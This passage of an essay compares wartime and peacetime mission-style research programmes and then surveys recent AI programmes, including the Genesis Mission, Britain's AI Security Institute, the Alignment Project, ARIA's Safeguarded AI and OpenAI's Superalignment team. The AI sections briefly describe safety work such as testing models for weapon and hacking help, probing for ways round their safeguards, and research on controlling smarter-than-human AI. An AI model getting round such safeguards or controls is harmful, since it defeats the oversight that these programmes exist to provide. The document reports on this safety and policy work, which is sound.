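Most observers think the energy programmes achieved the least. A shortage of money cannot fully explain this, because between 1975 and 1980 they received about as much per year as Apollo and about 50% more than the Manhattan Project. But their funding was a much smaller share of the economy. That share is probably a better guide than annual spending to how much of the nation's talent each programme used, because engineers' pay rises as a country grows richer.

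Spending rose and fell quickly in all three cases, but for different reasons. Groves and NASA needed less money once they had built what they set out to build. Energy research lost much of its budget in the 1980s because oil became cheap.

### One goal and one customer

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit a month earlier. The only American spaceflight by then had lasted about fifteen minutes.

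NASA listed five goals for Apollo, including pre-eminence in space and the scientific exploration of the Moon, although the Congressional Research Service calls the program's goal clear and singular. The landing took priority, and it was the only goal that anyone could check on a particular date. NASA sent only one professional scientist to the Moon, the geologist Harrison Schmitt, on the last flight.

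Engineers already understood the physics of rockets and orbits when NASA chose how to reach the Moon in 1962. The agency considered flying one giant rocket straight to the surface, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or sending a small lander down from a mother ship circling the Moon. It chose the lander and dropped the other two options, whereas Groves had kept three routes to bomb material in 1942. NASA could compare its options by calculating weights and fuel, but Groves could not have calculated whether a diffusion barrier would survive. Building two kinds of Moon rocket would also have cost too much. The Saturn V alone accounted for $6.4 billion of Apollo's $19.4 billion cost, not adjusted for inflation.

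The rush to reach the Moon contributed to a launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts in their spacecraft in January 1967. NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. The program's success did not depend on anyone outside NASA buying a Saturn V, learning to use one, or giving anything up to make room for it.

### Energy after the oil embargo

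The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made energy a national emergency, and in April 1977 President Carter called the effort to deal with it the "moral equivalent of war". Congress merged about fifty energy offices and programmes into a new Department of Energy, which opened that October. The department had no single goal comparable to a Moon landing. According to the Congressional Research Service, energy research had at least three goals that sometimes conflicted: a variety of fuels and technologies, commercially viable products, and a cleaner environment. Making petrol from American coal, for example, would reduce oil imports but release more carbon dioxide than refining it from oil.

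Congress did set one definite target in 1980, when it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that industry considered too risky. It wanted the country to produce the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day from coal, shale and similar sources by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration gave the corporation little support, and it had management problems. It closed in 1986, far short of the target. The target was easy to check, but the fuel had to compete with imported oil, whereas Groves did not have to produce uranium at a price that would sell.

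Some much smaller energy projects did better. A National Research Council review in 2001 credited inexpensive work on refrigerator compressors, window coatings and fluorescent lighting with very large savings. Manufacturers could fit these improvements into products people were already buying.

The analogy was still in use in January 2009, when a House of Representatives bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence set seven targets at once, from cheap low-fuel cars to nuclear fusion. Several had a price limit. Biofuel could cost no more than 105 per cent of ordinary fuel, and carbon capture could add no more than 15 per cent to a coal plant's running costs. Such limits make sense only if private customers will decide whether to buy the product. The House rejected the plan in June by 256 votes to 172.

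### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. The Act allowed the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to send its budget request directly to the president. By 1977 the institute's budget had more than tripled since 1971.

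In 1971 nobody knew what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute funded a large search for them, much of it through contracts that its officials placed, as OSRD had done. The search produced little of immediate use to patients. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, working in San Francisco on a virus that causes tumours in chickens, reported that its cancer gene was a version of a gene that healthy birds carry. Biologists later showed that most cancers begin with damage to a cell's own genes. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that blocks the product of one such damaged gene, won American approval in 2001, thirty years after the National Cancer Act.

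The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and Elaine Smith wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war on cancer, and called for more of the money to go to prevention.

Defenders of the Act can fairly say that it trained a generation of biologists and helped pay for work like Bishop and Varmus's. That is a good argument for funding biology generously, but a weaker one for declaring a mission, because the campaigners had promised a cure by a certain date and the science could not supply one. No one in 1971 could have listed the possible routes to a cure and the problems with each, as Bush's section leaders could in 1942 for five ways of making the material for a bomb.

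Asking for such a list before announcing a deadline seems a sensible precaution. Expert doubt is not conclusive either, though, since even Fermi thought a bomb unlikely in early 1940.

Drug companies have had their own reasons to dislike targeted programmes. Foray and colleagues note that companies have generally wanted NIH to pay for basic research, which they can build on. An agency that developed its own treatments might undercut theirs.

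### Why climate change fits badly

The most influential case against using these models for climate change is a 2010 article by Mowery and colleagues. They agree that global warming is a grave threat and that governments must help pay for new technology. But they object that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single customer, the government that ran them, while clean technology has to win over power companies, drivers and dairy farmers all over the world.

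Most of these customers already own something that works. A power company considering a new kind of plant must compare its uncertain running costs with those of a plant its staff have operated for years. Early versions of a technology are also usually expensive and unreliable, as computers were in the 1950s. Customers have little reason to switch, because the price of coal or oil does not include the damage it does to the climate. Firms that expect few buyers do little research. Mowery and colleagues conclude that governments need to put a price on carbon, through a tax or a cap on emissions, and may also have to subsidise the first buyers, as Germany did with rooftop solar panels.

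Such subsidies also produce some of the knowledge that a research programme would, because operators discover faults and manufacturers learn to cut costs. Events since 2010 support this part of the argument. The price of solar panels fell by roughly nine tenths over the following decade, as factories, mostly in China, produced far more of them. One target in the 2009 House bill was a large solar plant that could produce electricity for ten cents a kilowatt-hour or less. By the end of the 2010s, developers were routinely building such plants without a new Manhattan Project.

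Replacing fossil fuels is also politically harder than building the bomb, because it threatens companies and workers in many countries, whereas the bomb put no established industry out of business. Mowery and colleagues point out that American presidents from Nixon to George W. Bush called for energy independence while they and Congress refused to tax oil heavily. Public research funding rose and fell with the price of oil, and private investors avoided technologies that might soon lose that support.

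Foray and colleagues extend the argument to other social challenges, such as disease. The Manhattan Project and Apollo ended when they met their objectives, but most present-day problems need work for decades, much of it at private expense. They recommend steady funding, competing technologies, open results, and trial installations where users can see a new method working, which is close to the opposite of a crash programme. They would set broad priorities centrally and leave much of the rest to others.

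Foray and colleagues treat American agricultural research as one of the better precedents. States choose many of the projects, researchers run field trials, and the Department of Agriculture helped new firms enter the hybrid seed business by making its seed lines widely available. They also warn that powerful users can capture a programme like this and steer it towards small improvements in what they already have.

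These arguments apply to climate change as a whole, but a mission could still suit one part of it. A government could reasonably set a date for a working carbon-capture plant, for example. Like the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, it would then face the problem of finding someone willing to pay for a second plant.

### The moon and the ghetto

Richard Nelson, an economist who co-wrote both papers, had been working on the limits of such analogies since the 1970s. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), he examined why a country that had put men on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city neighbourhoods, a question many Americans were asking.

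Part of his answer was political. Almost nobody lost anything if Apollo succeeded, but people disagreed about what better schools or housing would look like and who should pay for them. The other part, which he stressed more in later essays, was that nobody knew how to improve them. He compared vaccines with teaching reading. A vaccine that works in Boston will generally work in Chicago, and researchers can test it on a limited number of people before the public relies on it. A teaching method may succeed with one teacher and fail with the next, and a school cannot copy it exactly. Doctors' know-how has therefore accumulated much faster than teachers'.

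On this view, the ghetto did not mainly lack money or determination. Nelson's distinction also applies within the climate problem. Like a vaccine, a solar panel works much the same way in different places, provided there is sun, while persuading a town to accept a power line is more like teaching a class to read, because success depends more on the people involved.

### Six features

Gross and Sampat compared the missions in a table on six points: whether the problem has one specific technological solution, whether its customers are concentrated, whether users must change their habits, how much coordination with other agencies and countries would help, how large a part private firms play in deployment, and how much existing equipment has to be replaced. Climate change is the opposite of the Manhattan Project and Apollo on all six. OSRD falls in between, because its users were scattered and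 had to change their habits, but private firms did not have to deploy the results and there was little old equipment to replace.

Their questions mostly concern the users. The War on Cancer suggests adding one about the state of the science, and the wartime cases suggest another about urgency. Combined with Nelson's point about goals, they give a list of six features, the fit test, for judging whether a problem suits the wartime model:

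- The goal is definite, and an outsider could check whether the mission has met it.
- The sponsor is also the user.
- Enough basic science is in hand for specialists to say what stands in the way.
- One body can direct the work.
- Few people outside the programme have to adopt the result.
- The need is urgent enough to justify waste.

A sponsor who will use the result usually has little need to persuade outsiders, but a government that buys a vaccine for all its citizens may still have to convince them to take it.

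### Operation Warp Speed

The strongest modern success of the wartime model is Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme that the Trump administration announced on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, although new vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccines business at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and an Army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics. The budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by the autumn.

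The programme backed six main vaccine candidates, two of each of three types. Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, used mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions. Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK, made the protein in a factory. This spread protected the programme if one firm failed or a whole approach turned out to be faulty.

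The government also paid to manufacture doses before the trials had finished. Suppose a production line costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of working. Starting early wastes the money half the time, an expected loss of $500 million. If the vaccine works, it arrives perhaps six months sooner, so the expected gain is three months. Starting early is then worthwhile if each month of delay costs the country more than about $170 million. By December 2020 COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, so delay cost many times that. The same bet would not be worthwhile for a disease that kills a few dozen people a year.

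American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in the summer of 2022, but the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines never received American authorisation. A cautious official with money for only one candidate might well have chosen Sanofi and GSK, because they were two of the world's most experienced vaccine makers and were using a proven method, while no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine for general use.

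COVID-19 vaccine designers could start as soon as Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system.

The programme's share of the credit is less clear. Pfizer took no American money for development and still finished first, ahead of Moderna, which had accepted nearly $1 billion in development funding. Pfizer did have a $1.95 billion order, payable when it delivered an authorised vaccine, and its partner BioNTech had help from the German government. A guaranteed customer may therefore have mattered more to Pfizer than a research subsidy.

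Getting people vaccinated went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. A year later more than a third of the population, including children too young to be eligible, had not completed a first course.

Gross and Sampat see a clear resemblance between the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines and the wartime fission work. The government took a strong role in choosing technologies, supported parallel trials and funded production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But they think the wider American response was too narrow. Doctors also needed treatments, tests, contact tracing and better ways to run hospital wards, and NIH was slow to change direction, partly because it mostly funds projects that scientists propose. Gross and Sampat would have liked a single body, similar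 to OSRD, to manage research on all of these.

Their table lists no specific technological solution for COVID-19. But Operation Warp Speed had a definite goal, because officials had separated the well-defined task of developing a vaccine from the rest of the pandemic. Part of a problem may therefore pass the fit test even if the whole problem does not.

### Scoring the cases

The table applies the fit test to the wartime programmes and the peacetime cases. It also includes Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, which *New directions in innovation policy* (Owen, 2021) lists among the best-known failures of the older kind of mission.

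| Case | Definite goal | Sponsor is user | Science in hand | Central direction | Little outside adoption | Urgency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bomb in 1945 |
| Bletchley Park | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Regular decrypts |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Landing in 1969 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Two vaccines in 2020 |
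| Concorde | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Flew, barely sold |
| Climate change | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unfinished |
| Energy programmes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Mixed |
| War on Cancer | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No cure by 1976 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Climate change has a goal of sorts, since emissions can be measured, but no single invention would achieve it. It gets "partly" for urgency because the Congressional Research Service considers the threat probably gradual and long-term, though a climate scientist might reasonably object. Apollo gets the same score because losing the race to the Moon would have been humiliating, but less harmful than losing a war.

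Concorde helps to separate technical success from commercial demand, which the other cases combine. It had a definite goal and sound engineering, and the aircraft flew as its designers had promised. But it also needed airlines to buy it, and the only two that did, British Airways and Air France, belonged to the governments that had paid for its development.

### Broad goals, many projects

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who has done much to revive the idea of missions, takes Apollo as her example in *Mission Economy* (2021). She accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing and discusses Nelson's question. She replies that a mission can include many projects and solutions. In her view, a government should choose a broad challenge and turn it into a target with a date. It should then fund many projects in different industries, let the people doing the work propose the methods,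 and expect some projects to fail.

One mission she proposed to the European Commission was to make a hundred cities carbon-neutral by 2030. The European Union adopted a version of it and chose the cities in 2022. A city can count its emissions, so others can check the result, and each city can combine heating, transport and building work as it likes. This largely answers the objection that climate change has no single technological solution. People outside the project still have to adopt the results, because a mayor cannot make every household replace its boiler.

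Sachs (2015) defends a mission for clean energy in similar terms. He signed up to the Global Apollo Programme, a British-led proposal for what he calls "directed technological change", the use of public money to steer invention towards a chosen purpose. Its founders wanted clean electricity to be cheaper than coal power within ten years and asked each country to spend 0.02 per cent of its GDP on the research, a twentieth of Apollo's peak share. Despite its name, the proposal resembles the agricultural model more than Apollo, because it relies on many national programmes working towards a price target.

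Owen accepts that missions can be useful but thinks governments should choose only a few, each with a clear objective and a timeline. The British industrial strategy of 2017 had four "grand challenges": AI and data, an ageing population, growth with lower emissions, and new kinds of transport. These were subjects more than goals, although officials later attached some targets to them. The government abandoned the strategy in 2021, before anyone could tell whether it was working. In a foreword to Owen's paper, the economist Andy Haldane cites Britain's own vaccine programme as a model mission but leaves open whether the approach would work outside a crisis.

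Mazzucato's version is harder to test than Stine's or Nelson's. If a broad mission funds a hundred projects and ten succeed, its supporters can point to the ten, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded with ordinary grants. A target with a date is the best protection against this selective accounting, provided the government does not quietly change the target.

### What eight cases can establish

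Eight cases are too few to show which of the six features matters most. Even if each feature is scored only as present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and cases that score well on one feature tend to score well on the others. The scorers also knew how each mission had turned out, which makes it easy to say that cancer science was not ready in 1971 and that mRNA vaccine science was ready in 2020. The fit test is also based on several of the cases it scores, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that it would predict the outcome of a new one.

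A single case can still disprove a general claim. The energy programmes show that a budget as large as Apollo's does not guarantee a comparable result, and Concorde shows that a definite goal and good engineering do not guarantee one either. Operation Warp Speed shows that a mission can meet its technical goal even when millions of people have to adopt the result, but it does not show that they will adopt it.

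It would be fairer to try the fit test on missions whose outcomes are not yet known. The European cities could be scored this way, since their deadline is 2030.

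## Recent AI programmes: what was funded and how it was organised

Several AI programmes are also missions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Since 2023 the American and British governments have funded AI research on a new scale, and the AI company OpenAI has started and closed a mission of its own. Officials have compared some of these programmes to wartime or emergency projects, but the programmes fund very different things. The largest American one uses AI to speed up other sciences. The British ones mostly fund AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

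### A proposal to Congress

The most literal call for a new Manhattan Project in AI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of relations with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

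The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the industry a DX rating, which moves an order to the front of an American supplier's queue, much as Groves's AAA ratings did. The commission borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and use of government buying power, but did not name a laboratory, director, budget or date. The aim was to reach AGI before China, and the recommendation had no safety component. Congress has not set up the programme.

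### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose, which differed from the commission's, was to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy runs most of it, under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The department inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge from the Manhattan Project.

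Trump's order required the Department of Energy to build a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform, through which researchers could use its supercomputers, its scientific data and AI models from industry. The department first committed over $320 million, in December 2025, to begin the platform and related work (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). It then opened a competition for research teams. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited groups from different disciplines to apply AI to more than twenty national challenges.

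The Department of Energy received over 5,000 proposals, the largest response to any of its funding calls, and on 22 July 2026 it chose 278, fewer than 6%. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 awards led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations, with 342 institutions taking part. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that Los Alamos leads seven of the projects.

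Nearly all of the 278 awards were first-phase awards, which *Energy Department Unveils $293 Million Genesis Mission for AI-Driven Science* (Almeida, 2026) puts at $500,000 to $750,000 each. If all but one were of that size, they would total about $140 million to $210 million. The exception was Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, which received $60 million over three years. It aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one, according to *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026).

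First-phase teams have nine months to show that their method works and can then compete for a larger second-phase award. An article reposted by the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), reports that the director of Oak Ridge expects perhaps one team in ten to get through. It also reports that some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research and that teams will choose projects they can demonstrate quickly. OSRD's six-month contracts put similar pressure on researchers, but OSRD usually extended the contracts of teams that were doing well. If the Oak Ridge estimate is right, most Genesis teams that do well will still have to stop or find other money.

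In October the department added twelve second-phase awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six first-phase awards. These brought the first year's total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer replica of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that other groups can train models on it. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, hopes to cut the time it takes to design certain specialised chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

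### A portfolio of grants

The Genesis projects are not rivals in the way the five wartime routes to bomb material were. A working replica of a fusion machine would not remove the need for a database of RNA structures, and no single result would complete the mission. Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to name such a result when they discussed what success would mean before an audience in Chicago in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

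A closer wartime parallel is OSRD's Committee on Medical Research, which also had expert reviewers choose among laboratories' own proposals. The patent terms are similar too. Genesis teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, roughly the terms that companies won from OSRD in its "long form". One difference is that the armed services told wartime doctors which diseases mattered most, while most Genesis projects have no user waiting for the result.

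The target of doubling productivity is also difficult to check. Gil applies it to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year, most of it private. Economists disagree about how to measure what this spending produces, and AI companies are changing how scientists work whether or not the government runs a mission. Before the department had chosen its projects, *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, advised it to simplify its goals and prefer challenges with measurable outcomes. Some projects meet that standard, such as Prometheus, which aims to halve the cost of running a reactor.

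None of the money is chiefly for AI safety. The eighteen challenges the White House announced in July range from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to the design of nuclear weapon components, and none is about making AI systems safe or controllable.

### Five billion dollars, and whose

The figure most often attached to the Genesis Mission is $5 billion. It comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published on the day the department named its 278 projects. It covers commitments by more than fifteen federal agencies, from NASA to the Department of Agriculture, and includes data and the use of research facilities as well as grants. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), a report for The Next Web, mistakenly describes the $5 billion as paying for the 278 projects. That would make the average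 award about $18 million, but nearly all of them were under $1 million. The White House did not break the $5 billion down by agency or separate new money from funding for existing programmes, so it is a poor measure of what the mission has added to federal research.

Industry has promised another $2.5 billion, which FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* describes as computing power, access to models and similar help. Companies probably value this help at the prices they charge customers, which are higher than what it costs them to provide. Still, this reverses the wartime arrangement with DuPont, whose costs the government paid.

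Congress has been less generous. Both chambers turned down the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year. In November the Senate's appropriations committee published a draft that would cap Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop, and he called Congress his highest priority. Unlike Groves, who could largely ignore Congress, Gil has to give demonstrations to its committees.

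He also has to reassure other scientists. In an interview, he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, had earlier welcomed the Genesis Mission but warned that cuts elsewhere in the department would damage the mission. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), she pointed to cancelled grants and a proposed 7 per cent cut to the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. If she is right, part of the mission's budget is money moved from other kinds of research.

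After a year, the results are mostly preparations. The Department of Energy has opened the platform, made hundreds of datasets usable by AI systems, and signed up about seventy organisations to a consortium of partners. It has also released some models for public download and has a $1 billion partnership with Japan. The first-phase teams chosen in July cannot finish before spring 2027, so evidence about the science will take longer.

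### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a body whose name suggests a crash programme. The name reflects a change in official vocabulary. An order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The department's October awards used the new term for what it had called AI in July.

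The Super Intelligence Force is a committee headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former corporate lawyer. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the force will not work as an AI research laboratory.

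Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. The group will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to respond under existing law. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites The Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter for these duties. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026, Semafor) reports that the group had formally adopted the charter by the middle of October. The report is due at the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement.

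The force has also begun to follow up a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Its members met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. These steps towards supervising AI developers may matter more for safety than anything in the Genesis Mission, but they involve no research budget.

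### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

The British government's programme began in April 2023 with £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines early and reported directly to the prime minister. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it. Hogarth said that when he arrived, the department responsible for AI had only one researcher with experience of the most advanced models.

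He recruited much as Denniston had, through people who already knew the field. Some early staff came on loan from universities, and his advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ. Unlike Denniston, he could also advertise. The taskforce offered interesting work and early access to new models, and it later paid its most senior technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but modest for a leading AI company.

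At the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, when they wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security and leave questions such as bias to others.

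AISI has had about £66 million a year and employs more than a hundred technical staff. The senior ones include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Most of its work is testing whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and looking for ways round their safeguards. In 2024 AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use, and worked with its American counterpart to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It depends on the companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, because no British law requires them to provide it.

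Like the staff at Bletchley, AISI's researchers study systems that other people built and that keep changing. The resemblance is otherwise limited, since AISI has perhaps a fiftieth of the wartime agency's staff and produces judgements about risk.

### Grants for alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AISI does some of it in-house and funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. These figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

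Researchers receive money, computing power and advice from AISI's own scientists. Dividing the £27 million among the first 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, but the real figure is probably lower because the department expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Fourteen organisations besides AISI support the fund, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI therefore relies on some of the companies whose models it tests to help pay for alignment research. Its advisers come mostly from universities, and any one backer would find it difficult to steer sixty separate teams.

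When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the field needed independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". This is the usual argument for parallel approaches, applied at a very small scale. But the Alignment Project has no one like Groves, who could drop a method and move its money elsewhere. Each team works on the problem it proposed until its grant ends.

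A second British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has taken a more directed approach. The government set it up in 2023 to back ambitious research, and its programme directors have unusual freedom to choose a goal and the teams to pursue it. David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist, designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around the idea that an AI system should come with something like a mathematical proof of safety before it is trusted with a dangerous job.

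Suppose an AI system is to help balance a country's electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties, and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI then proposes a way of running the grid, along with a proof that, if the model is right, the chance of an overload stays below an agreed limit. A much simpler program checks the proof and would reject a false one, so nobody has to understand how the AI reached its answer.

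The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and such models take even engineers a long time to write. ARIA has therefore funded better mathematical languages and tools for describing physical systems, as well as trial applications where a proof would be valuable. The programme is narrower than the Alignment Project, and one person's judgement shaped it. If the idea is wrong, or useful only for power grids and similar machinery, most of the £59 million will have been spent on tools for purposes other than the programme's own.

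### OpenAI's four-year team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had run its alignment research. They planned to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one, check that it could be trusted, and then use a great deal of computing power to run many copies of it on the rest of the problem.

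OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date". Read literally, the promise covered a fixed amount, which would have become a smaller share of the total each year as the company quickly bought more computing power.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on how people might train a system more capable than they are. They used a small model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, to label training examples for GPT-4, then the company's best model. GPT-4 outperformed the small model. With a method that reinforced its own confident answers, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but its results were much weaker on judging chat replies. The team and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

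Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, ten months into the four-year programme, and within days OpenAI confirmed that it had broken up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

OpenAI said that spreading the work across the company would make it more effective. But Leike wrote on social media that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time about the company's priorities, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever gave no such reasons and said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. He had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, a decision the company reversed within days, so he may have been unable to stay whatever happened to the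 team.

Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised fifth and had repeatedly refused requests for more computing power. Some of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the fifth, or whether it was due all at once or over four years. Leike's public statement supports the main point, but OpenAI has not published figures for the computing power it gave the team, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. It seems clear that the promise did not bind the company when other parts of it wanted the same machines. Groves had the president's backing in his disputes over copper and steel, whereas Leike had to make his case to executives who also had products to launch.

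### Wartime budgets and data centres

The table converts the main sums into approximate 2026 dollars, using consumer prices and a rate of about $1.35 to the pound.

| Programme | What the sum covers | 2026 dollars, billion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Whole cost to 1946 | 35 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Budget in autumn 2020 | 23 |
| OSRD | Research spending, 1940–47 | 10 |
| GC&CS | Wartime costs that historians have traced | 0.6–1 |
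| Genesis Mission | Commitments by all federal agencies | over 5 |
| Genesis Mission | Senate draft for the Department of Energy, one year | 0.47 |
| AISI | One year | 0.09 |
| Safeguarded AI | Whole programme | 0.08 |
| Alignment Project | Fund in February 2026 | 0.04 |

Adjusting only for inflation understates the scale of the wartime effort, because the American economy was much smaller then. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share today would be around $125 billion in a single year, more than 250 times the Senate's figure for the Genesis Mission.

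AI companies already spend more than that. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly data centres and their chips, and planned to spend much more in 2026. At the 2025 rate, their spending would equal the cost of the Manhattan Project in about a month, AISI's annual budget in two hours and the Alignment Project's funding in less than an hour.

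These companies are building facilities to sell a service, and some of the capacity has nothing to do with AI. Their capital spending is still a reasonable counterpart to spending on the bomb, most of which also went on facilities. It is a poor counterpart to alignment grants, which pay mainly for people. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers and do not publish what they spend on them, so the British figures cover only part of total alignment spending.

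OSRD's search for malaria drugs is a fairer comparison for the Alignment Project, because it too divided a problem among many separate laboratories. Its 78 contracts would be worth about $90 million today, roughly two and a half times the size of the Alignment Project, although the search was one of OSRD's smaller programmes. The average malaria contract would be worth a little over $1 million, nearly twice what the average alignment grant could have been. The alignment fund is therefore small by wartime standards, but not absurdly so, and the amount each team receives is not far from what OSRD thought a laboratory needed to test a batch of compounds.

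## Whether the model suits AI safety research

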